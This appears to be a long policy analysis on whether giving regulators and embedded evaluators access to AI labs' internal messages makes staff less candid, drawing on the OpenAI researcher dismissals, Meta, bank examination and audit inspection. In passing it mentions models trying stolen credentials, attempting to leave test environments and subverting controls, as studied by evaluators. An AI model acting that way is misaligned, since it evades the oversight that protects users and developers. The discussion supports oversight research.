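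The case did show one person choosing how to send a message because he feared who might read it. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors that accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of dishonesty. A law firm's review later concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He had also kept it from Altman. He feared people inside the company, and the precaution failed, because Musk's lawyers questioned him about the memo under oath.

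In a separate case, authors suing OpenAI over copyright wanted to know why it had deleted two sets of books from LibGen, a pirate library. OpenAI said its staff's Slack messages about the deletion were privileged. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over most of them because they contained neither legal advice nor requests for it. The judge noted that a company lawyer had contributed to one channel only once, to suggest changing its name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". OpenAI said it would appeal. The new name is a small example of the softer wording that General Motors taught its engineers, but it doesn't show how the engineers in the channel wrote.

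In March 2026, an internal Anthropic post in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, attacked OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon leaked to the press. Amodei apologised for the tone and said that the post did not reflect his considered views. Other staff may have concluded that they should write every post as if a journalist will read it, but nobody has documented that they did. A leak differs from a regulator's demand because no rule limits what a journalist may publish.

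### The OpenAI dismissals

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the end of September 2026 have made the most direct claim of a chilling effect at an AI lab. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the July attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

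They report being given different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

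OpenAI says an investigation found that all three fired researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The company denies that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken or how it protects staff who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report of 8 October. METR declined to comment. No outside review is known to have tested either account.

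In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published that day, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their former colleagues have become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They blame uncertainty as much as the dismissals. If conduct that was acceptable last month can now end someone's career, staff have to guess what is allowed, and cautious people will avoid anything that might not be. The researchers therefore ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

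This is weak evidence of how many people changed their behaviour. The three were in a dispute with the company, had left it, and wrote only a week later. They probably did hear from frightened colleagues, but colleagues who felt no different had less reason to get in touch. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) is also weak evidence of this. It is an opinion piece by someone who helps AI employees blow the whistle, and it treats the dismissals as a warning against letting labs oversee themselves.

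In the letter, the researchers express fear of their employer. They never mention a subpoena, and they want outsiders to see more of OpenAI's work. A regulator could still have contributed indirectly, since a company under investigation has more reason to control what information gets out. California served its subpoena on 29 September, two days before the dismissals became public, but there is no evidence that it influenced them.

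The dates also make later changes hard to interpret. The FTC's demand followed on 14 October, so an OpenAI engineer who became more guarded that month might have been reacting to the demand, the dismissals, or both.

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, has not come true. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four organisations on 16 November. The programme is narrower than the employee-like access that Altman promised in September, and many safety researchers think it falls far short (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

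Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had checked for sensitive details and sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns. So OpenAI's staff had reason to be careful with outsiders two years before any regulator demanded records of the July attack.

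### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

Meta, which develops AI models as well as social networks and virtual-reality headsets, is the subject of the clearest claim that a company changed what its researchers wrote because outsiders had read their work. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen gave journalists, Congress and the SEC thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

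Four current and former Meta employees, who gave Congress documents in 2025, say that about six weeks after the leak became public, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. It told researchers they could reduce the risk by involving lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications from "adverse parties", or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

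One of the four, Jason Sattizahn, also said that his manager had made him delete a recording from a study of virtual reality in Germany. In it, a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother on Meta's platform. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the employees' broader account a false narrative assembled from a few examples. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

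That number doesn't settle the dispute because it leaves out how many studies researchers proposed, how many they never bothered to propose, and what the lawyers removed from those that went ahead.

A court has examined part of the question in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers. In October 2025, the judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said that these were ordinary conversations with lawyers and that nobody had destroyed any research. The ruling came before any trial and decided which documents the District could see. It was not a final judgment about what Meta did.

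If the employees' account is right, outside readers reduced candour at Meta mainly because the company's lawyers advised researchers to write more vaguely. Researchers could have followed that advice without being afraid of anyone. The trigger was a leak to the press, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a regulator read the same research under a duty of confidentiality. Meta's researchers were also studying customers, whereas a lab researcher with a leaky test environment needs an answer from her colleagues the same day.

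### Statements from staff, and the missing measurements

Complaints about restricted speech at AI labs began before the recent investigations. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He attributed it to the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. Two months later, Miles Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years, citing tighter limits on what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). Tom Cunningham, an economist, later told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was becoming "a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", which an executive rejected in an internal memo, according to Windows Central.

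All three had left or were leaving, and all were talking about publications. Staff could remain frank in chat even if their company restricted what they published. But these statements show that a study starting in 2026 would have a baseline in which some people already felt unable to speak freely.

Some staff have raised concerns publicly. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes a public letter in which current and former employees asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks. About half of the signatories withheld their names. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slower pace of development, according to NPR, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. New York had served its subpoena on OpenAI the month before, so the prospect of investigators evidently did not stop these people from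 speaking out. But signing a general statement with a thousand others is safer than writing that a particular colleague's test environment leaks.

So far there are only these statements, and no measurements. No AI lab has published its rules on how staff should write about risk, or a staff survey on whether the prospect of an outside reader changes what people write. Google's and General Motors' writing rules became public only through investigations and lawsuits. Labs may well have internal surveys on whether staff feel able to speak up, but a yes-or-no answer would not show whom people were afraid of.

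### A trial that a lab could run

A lab could measure the effect by giving an embedded evaluator access to different teams' messages starting on different dates. Suppose the lab has twelve teams of twenty people. It randomly assigns the teams to three groups of four, and the evaluator gains access to one more group's messages every three months.

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
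| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Group B | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Group C | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

Without the lottery, managers would probably start with their most confident teams. Staggering the dates helps separate the effect of access from other changes during the year. Suppose group A's plain written concerns fall from 20 a month to 14 once the evaluator arrives, while those in the closed groups fall from 20 to 18. Two of the six would probably have disappeared anyway, perhaps because a project ended, so the estimated effect of access is a drop of four concerns a month.

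The lab would then need several measures, because people can hold back in different ways.

| What to track | How to count it | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written risk concerns | Messages that describe a specific possible hazard, per person | There may be fewer hazards |
| Disagreement | Share of test plans and launch decisions that draw a written objection | The plans may have improved |
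| Hedged wording | Gap between the author's real confidence and the confidence readers infer | Some doubt is accurate |
| Shifts to calls | Calls that begin within an hour of a written concern | Some problems are easier to discuss aloud |
| Anonymous answers | "Last month, did you leave a safety concern out of writing?" and, if so, whose reaction was the reason | People may not trust the anonymity |
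| Known incidents | Share that staff reported | Nobody knows about every incident |

Hedging is the hardest to measure, because a count of words like "might" would include honest uncertainty. The lab could instead pick messages at random and ask each writer, on the day the message was sent, how likely they think it is that the problem is real. Other engineers, who don't know whether the team is open or closed, would read the message and estimate the writer's answer. If writers average 70 per cent and readers estimate 40, the messages understate the writers' concern by 30 points. Access has made wording softer if that gap widens in the open teams but not in the closed ones.

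Software could sort messages by topic, as researchers did with the Federal Reserve's transcripts. People would still have to check a sample, because engineers often raise serious problems as jokes or questions.

The measures are more useful together. If written concerns fall while calls increase and staff still report the same share of known incidents, people are probably still raising most of their concerns, but off the record. If the share of incidents reported falls too, people are more likely to be keeping problems to themselves.

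The survey question about whose reaction people feared would distinguish fear of the regulator from fear of the employer. Its answer options should include at least the person's manager, company lawyers, colleagues, journalists, evaluators and government investigators, and people should be able to choose more than one.

This trial could not measure fear of a prosecutor, because prosecutors can already demand messages from all twelve teams. A cheaper experiment could come closer to measuring it. Each participant sees the same invented log, in which a model tries a stolen password, and writes the message they would post about it. Researchers randomly tell each participant either that only teammates read the channel, or that company lawyers, an evaluator or the FTC read it too. Comparing the messages would show which reader makes people most careful. Because the danger is imaginary, participants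 may write more freely than they would at work, or may write what they think the lab wants to see.

### Counting reports against known incidents

Counting reports alone can give the wrong answer even about the direction of the change. Suppose a lab finds the following after giving an evaluator access.

| | Before access | After access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents known from an independent source | 50 | 30 |
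| Of these, incidents that staff reported | 40 | 30 |
| Share reported | 80% | 100% |

Staff used to miss or keep quiet about ten incidents, and now they report every one. Reports have still fallen by a quarter because the lab has fewer incidents, and a critic of outside access could present that fall as a chilling effect. It would be just as easy to mistake worse reporting for better. If reports had risen from 40 to 45 while known incidents rose from 50 to 90, the lab might celebrate its open culture even though the share reported had dropped to half.

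The calculation depends on finding incidents without relying on staff to report them, much as federal inspectors searched patients' medical records for harm that hospitals had not reported. A lab could have reviewers search the logs of its AI agents every month for attempts to leave a test environment or use a forbidden credential. Monitoring alerts would work less well, because an engineer who receives one learns about the incident from it, and the lab can't hold back a real alert for a study.

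The lab could also plant faults, for example by leaving a harmless fake password where a model under test will find it, and see whether anyone mentions the result. Because the lab knows how many faults it planted, its count doesn't depend on reviewers finding them all. It would have to tell staff in general terms that such exercises happen, and end each one quickly so that nobody wastes much time on a problem that doesn't exist.

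Reviewers should also grade each incident's severity before they know whether anyone reported it. A lab could report 95 per cent of its incidents and still have a dangerous gap in its reporting if the other 5 per cent were the most severe.

### Small numbers, watched staff and privacy

Serious incidents are rare, which makes the results uncertain. In the example above, if staff had been equally likely to report an incident in both periods, all ten unreported incidents would fall in the first period by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A smaller lab might have the same percentages but fewer incidents, with 8 of 10 reported in the first period and 6 of 6 in the second. Both unreported incidents would then fall in the first period by chance 37.5 per cent of the time. Planted faults can reduce this uncertainty because the lab decides how many to plant.

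People on the same team also influence one another. A manager who welcomes bad news can make all twenty people more open, so their answers aren't independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a team and ρ measures how similar teammates' answers are. With teams of twenty and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the lab's 240 people provide about as much information as 83 independent people. Several labs running the same trial and pooling their results would provide more information than one lab alone.

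Knowing about the trial may change how staff behave. They might report everything for a few weeks to make a good impression, or those in group C might write less because they know their turn is coming. A baseline from messages written before the lab announced the trial would avoid some of this. Running the trial for a full year gives the novelty time to wear off and a slower effect time to appear, as one did among the students in Zurich.

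The researchers who run the trial are also outside readers, but software could calculate most of the measures without anyone reading the messages. An independent group could keep team-level results from managers. An anonymous survey that asks for team, seniority and gender can still identify the only senior woman on a team, so results should cover groups large enough to hide an individual.

A list experiment is a more protective survey method because no one has to admit to holding back a concern. Half of the staff see four ordinary statements about their work and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I left a safety concern out of writing because of who might read it." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, the difference suggests that 20 per cent of people left out a concern for that reason. But the estimate is less precise than one from a direct question.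 With 120 people in each half, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, against 5 for a direct question to all 240.

Investigators could also demand the study's results. A spreadsheet of concerns that employees had chosen not to write down would be useful evidence for anyone suing the lab, so its lawyers might well oppose the study. Deleting individual answers on a schedule would help, but a lab that already expects a lawsuit may have to keep them. Before the study begins, the lab could ask the agencies investigating it to agree in writing not to seek individual answers, although that agreement would not bind private plaintiffs.

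### Comparisons that need no new trial

Some of the data probably already exists, because the companies have a duty to preserve messages. OpenAI and Anthropic both received the FTC's demands on 14 October, but only OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers. An independent statistician could run the same software over both companies' chat archives and publish only the totals. If plain warnings fell at OpenAI from the start of October but held steady at Anthropic, the more likely cause would be fear of the employer. A fall at both from mid-October would suggest that the FTC's demands were the cause. The comparison would be more a clue than a measurement, because Anthropic's staff also read about the dismissals and both companies were dealing with other investigations.

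OpenAI's embedded assessments are another change with a known date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, will have six people working inside the company for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see selected models, safety evaluations, transcripts of model behaviour and safety-case documents.

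Transluce's published terms do not include access to team chats, so its visit can't show how people write when an evaluator reads everything. It could show whether an evaluator's presence in the building makes nearby teams more guarded. OpenAI would need to decide what to measure and collect a baseline now, before staff get used to the visitors.

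## Limits on what overseers may read, keep and pass on

Transluce can't read OpenAI's team chats, so the researcher in the example can post about the leaky test environment without wondering how Transluce's evaluators will interpret it, but they also won't learn about the leak from her post. An agreement could instead let the evaluator read the post but restrict what happens to it afterwards. Such restrictions may preserve more oversight than blocking access, if staff trust them.

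### What an access agreement has to settle

A lab could open its incident channels and the comments on its test plans, and keep direct messages and small team chats closed. Employees would then worry less about an outsider reading their half-formed thoughts, and the Fed's transcripts suggest that informal discussion suffers most from an audience. But the overseer might miss a message like the Boeing engineer's 2015 question about a single sensor. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. Leaving some channels closed would make that move easy. They also point out that messaging channels are hard to open selectively, because safety discussions sit next to personal information and business strategy.

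Access can be continuous or on request. If an overseer has to name an incident and ask for the messages about it, outsiders will never see most of what staff write. The overseer will also usually know how the incident ended, which in Prat's model weakens the incentive to conform. But nobody can request messages about a leak they have never heard of. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because labs change their systems so quickly, and they note that a predictable schedule gives a lab time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. One compromise is to open messages automatically after, say, three months, when many early guesses have proved right or wrong. The overseer would see the researcher's question about the login attempt too late to help, but could still notice that nobody had answered.

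Someone also has to remove private and privileged material. A team channel may mention a colleague's illness or a complaint about a manager, which people reasonably don't want an evaluator to read. The lab's own lawyers know the material best, but they may withhold too much, as a judge found in the copyright case authors brought against OpenAI. An independent lawyer would be more neutral, but slower and more expensive. If a privileged message slips through, the agreement can oblige the evaluator to return it. A plaintiff could still argue that the lab gave up the privilege, because under the federal rules of evidence the agreement binds only those who signed it unless a court adopts it in an order.

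Limits on copying address the fear that a clumsy sentence will be kept in someone else's files and turn up in another case. According to Charnock and colleagues, European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices on a bank's premises and have read-only access to its systems. However, an evaluator without copies may be unable to prove what it read, and the lab could later change the message. A partial solution is to record a hash, a short code that is calculated from a text and changes if any character is altered. The evaluator could use the hash to check a later copy without keeping the text, but it would not help if the lab had deleted the message.

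A ban on passing material to other agencies or to private litigants addresses a different fear, that a message written about one problem will be used in a case about another. But an agency that could stop a danger may then never hear of it. If the ban also covers legislators, they will find it harder to check whether the overseer is doing its job.

The most valuable promise to the researcher would be that her message cannot support a penalty, much like the promise US pilots have for flight data. To be effective, it would also have to stop an agency from punishing her with evidence it found only because of her message, a rule that is hard to enforce. This promise would also weaken oversight the most. If messages showed that managers knew about the leak and ran the test anyway, the regulator could not act on them. A narrower rule could protect only the researcher from the regulator, but the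 company's lawyers would then still have a reason to discourage her from writing.

The simple model of the choice to write gives a rough idea of how strong these promises need to be. Suppose an evaluator reads every message (p = 1). With the earlier numbers, a plain warning is worth 110 − 1,000h to the researcher, a hedged one 88 − 200h and a spoken one 70. She writes plainly as long as h, the chance that being read harms her, is below 0.0275, or about 1 in 36. In this model, an evaluator could therefore read everything without making her more guarded, if its promises kept h below that level.

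But the expected losses from different readers add up. If the FTC or a plaintiff also has an even chance of getting the same message, with h at 0.1, the plain warning is worth at most 60 and the hedged one 78, so she hedges even if the evaluator poses no danger. A strict rule for one overseer therefore achieves little while another who is not bound by it can obtain the same message.

### Bank examiners

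Outsiders have been examining US banks' records for much longer than AI labs' records. Federal examiners can examine all of a national bank's affairs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, keeps examiners on site continuously at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues cite this arrangement as a model for AI labs. The examiners read loan files and board minutes, question staff, rate the bank and list the problems it must fix.

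Bank regulators treat their reports, ratings and related correspondence as confidential supervisory information. This information belongs to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy, so a bank may not publish its own rating. Shareholders who sue the bank and want an examination report have to ask the regulator. If it refuses, they can go to court, where the regulator can claim the bank examination privilege. In a 1992 case brought by shareholders of a bank's parent company, a federal appeals court reasoned that supervision depends on constant informal exchange, so managers have to be open with examiners and examiners have to be frank about their concerns. The privilege covers examiners' opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and a judge can override it if the plaintiffs' need is strong enough.

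If a company voluntarily gives a government agency its lawyer's confidential advice, most federal appeals courts will let private plaintiffs have it too. Since 2006, however, a federal statute has allowed a bank to show its banking regulator a lawyer's memo warning that a lending programme may be illegal, and keep attorney-client privilege against everyone else. An AI lab that volunteered a similar memo to the FTC would have no equivalent protection.

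The banking rules limit who can see the material after the examiners do, but they do not protect the bank from the regulator. It can use what the examiners find to fine the bank or remove an executive, and it can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. The rules also do not cover the bank's own business records. A loan officer's email about reckless lending remains open to discovery, although the examiner's comments on it may not be. Similar rules at an AI lab would protect an overseer's notes about the researcher's post but not the post itself.

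Some evidence suggests that companies care about these protections. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, the 2006 statute did not name it. Banks worried about giving it privileged documents, and the bureau's assurances that they would lose nothing did not fully satisfy them. Congress added the bureau to the statute in December 2012. But this episode concerned lawyers' memos and the companies' own legal exposure, so it doesn't show that loan officers speak more freely to examiners because plaintiffs can't read the report. The confidentiality rules apply to every bank, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

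The main objection is that secrecy protects the regulator from scrutiny as well as the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve disclosed this the following month, in a review that criticised its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. They had planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank collapsed first. Depositors and shareholders had seen none of the findings, so they could not press the bank to fix its problems or ask why the Fed was waiting. But publishing the findings earlier might have caused the run on deposits that the supervisors hoped to avoid, and AI labs don't face that danger in the same form.

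Examiners may not be candid among themselves either. In 2009, David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request. He found that examiners deferred too much to banks and that staff were afraid to speak up internally. The review was confidential and became public only because a commission investigating the financial crisis released it.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) studied what happened after a 1989 law required US bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders. Regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner, which supports the case against secrecy. But they also relied more on publicly visible signals and used more boilerplate in the orders. Some of these changes may be due to the savings and loan crisis, which happened around the same time, although Kleymenova and Tomy tried to account for it.

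### A year to fix the problem

In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. Their report has two parts. The Board publishes the part about deficient audits, without naming the audited companies, but at first withholds any criticism of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors.

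The audit firm has twelve months from the date of the report to address these criticisms. If it satisfies the Board, the criticisms stay confidential permanently. Otherwise, the Board publishes them. The statute also keeps material that the Board collects or writes for an inspection out of civil lawsuits, even if the Board shares it with the Securities and Exchange Commission or certain other authorities. However, a plaintiff can still demand the original working papers from the firm.

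For an AI lab, this would mean that an evaluator who found a gap in the monitoring software gave the lab a fixed time to close it, and published the finding only if the lab failed. Staff could discuss the gap frankly without expecting press coverage the following week. But the public might never learn that the software had missed something for months. A year is also very long for an AI lab, which may release several models in that time. Security researchers who find flaws in software commonly give its maker 90 days to fix them.

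Criticisms can also stay private for far longer than a year, even when a firm misses its deadline. In October 2011, the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls that it had sent the firm in May 2008. It had never before published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms. Companies that hired Deloitte in those three years, and investors who relied on its audits, did not know about the criticisms or the missed deadline.

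The threat of publication does seem to matter to audit firms. Nagy (2014) found that they lost market share after the Board published such criticisms, so they have a financial reason to fix problems in time. There is also evidence that inspection itself improves audits. Some countries used to keep the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors the Board could inspect were more willing than these firms to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Paying clients don't welcome such warnings, so the prospect of an outside reader made the auditors more outspoken, at least in their formal opinions. But neither study isolates the effect of the one-year secrecy, or measures how frankly auditors talk to inspectors or to one another.

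An AI lab that knew which channels an evaluator would sample could alter them beforehand, which is an argument for choosing the sample at random and shortly before the review. Something similar happened at KPMG, where some partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff revised the paperwork for those audits after the work was supposedly complete. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

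### Promises of employee-level access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the lab's own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators who could follow the decisions behind a model and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

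More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations proposed some standards on the same day, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked labs to do the following:

- Choose independent evaluators who keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
- Bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
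- Let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a few specified interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Refrain from retaliating against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
- Give evaluators the access that senior employees doing similar work have, including "candid and direct one-on-one communication" with relevant staff.

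These conditions protect evaluators from the lab, but none protects employees who speak to evaluators. An evaluator with full editorial control could in principle quote a researcher's remark in a public report. The signatories call their list incomplete, and a condition on how evaluators handle what staff tell them would be a natural addition.

Charnock and colleagues make a similar case for access to staff. People who run safety systems know things that nobody has written down, and an evaluator who talks to them can check whether the formal documents describe what happens in practice. They list interviews, meetings and messaging channels such as Slack as ways to observe staff. They recommend that a lab grant any further access an evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator that reason.

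OpenAI's November pilots offer much less access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI runs them voluntarily, but sees them as a retreat from Altman's promise.

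Closed chats help preserve candour because the pilots give OpenAI's engineers no reason to write differently. The company had also just dismissed three safety researchers, so opening every channel at once might have frightened people further. But nobody has published evidence that OpenAI closed the channels for this reason, and protecting trade secrets would explain the decision just as well.

### Apollo's rule on conversations with staff

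Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most ambitious pilot, in which Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

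Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz quotes the terms).

Suppose the researcher is on the approved list and tells an Apollo assessor that the monitors missed a model's login attempt. The assessor could look for the attempt in the transcripts and monitoring records. If the assessor finds it, Apollo can report it without relying on the researcher's word. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined.

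This could make her more willing to talk. Apollo can investigate her remark, but it will not make a public accusation based on her recollection alone. If she has misunderstood the log, her mistake will probably go no further. She can also speculate about other weaknesses, knowing that Apollo must check a guess before publishing it as a finding. Journalists often treat confidential tips similarly.

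However, the rule protects her mainly from the public, while OpenAI's former safety researchers say their colleagues fear the company. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only three people on the approved list know about the login attempt, OpenAI can easily guess who mentioned it. Apollo could reduce this risk by submitting claims in batches, mixing those from conversations with others it found in documents. It could also wait until several people had told it the same thing.

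The rule could suppress findings that exist only in people's memories. If a manager tells a team in a meeting not to repeat an awkward test, there may be no record of it, whereas a model's misbehavior is recorded in a transcript. Without access to chats, Apollo would struggle to establish independently that the instruction was given, and OpenAI would have little reason to confirm it. The findings most at risk are therefore those about the company's behavior rather than its models'. It is unclear whether matching accounts from five employees would count as independent proof, and a clear answer in the agreement would make a large difference.

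Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, but readers may not learn much from a disclosed refusal. OpenAI might refuse because a claim is false, because it can't tell whether the claim is true, or because the claim is true and embarrassing. One improvement would be to let someone other than management decide, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will already send that committee its complete, unredacted findings.

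### Who controls the evaluators' reports

Labs used to have firm control over publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) reports that OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report appeared in the documents that accompany its models. Evaluators who tested a model before release needed approval to publish their results.

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have lab employees watch the embedded teams at work.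 That might protect secrets, but an engineer would be unlikely to confide in an evaluator while a colleague listened.

Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR was receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR evaluators had moved in, and Anthropic could not veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

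The outcome appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

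Anthropic has therefore kept its promise not to block conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Its right to redact was also wider than the one Amodei had proposed. Charnock and colleagues summarise his proposal as covering security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information. Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since evidence about how fast a lab can develop new models is itself commercially valuable.

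| Assessment | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Whether redactions matter to the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Any non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
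| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable; unconfirmed remarks by staff | The effect of redactions and of declined attestations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions; refused requests for access |

Transluce's last restriction could matter a great deal because the July attack involved unreleased models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an unreleased model this month, it could tell OpenAI and the board's committee but not the public.

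None of these terms was written mainly to protect staff. Redaction can still help them, because a lab can remove a quotation that would identify someone, but the lab can also remove an employee's warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and state whether redactions affect their conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a lab block publication as long as it disclosed that an assessment had taken place. This might persuade a reluctant lab to take part, but it would also let the lab withhold the worst findings.

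### When a court or agency wants the evaluator's notes

A private evaluator's notes have much weaker protection than a bank examiner's. A party to a lawsuit can subpoena people who have nothing to do with the dispute, and the evaluator's contract with the lab doesn't bind that party or the FTC.

Having a lab's lawyers commission the assessment may not make the notes privileged. Capital One tried this with a security consultant's report on its data breach. In 2020, a federal court rejected the claim, largely because the bank already had the consultant on retainer and would have wanted much the same report for business reasons. The bank had also given copies to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. An embedded assessment meant to make models safer would face the same difficulty.

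A promise of confidentiality to interviewees is no safer. Between 2001 and 2006, researchers working with Boston College recorded former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, promising to keep each tape secret until the interviewee died. In 2011, the US Justice Department subpoenaed recordings on behalf of British authorities investigating a 1972 murder. A federal appeals court rejected the researchers' objections but later cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11. A murder inquiry is an unusually strong reason to override a promise, but a prosecutor investigating an AI attack that injured people would also have a strong reason.

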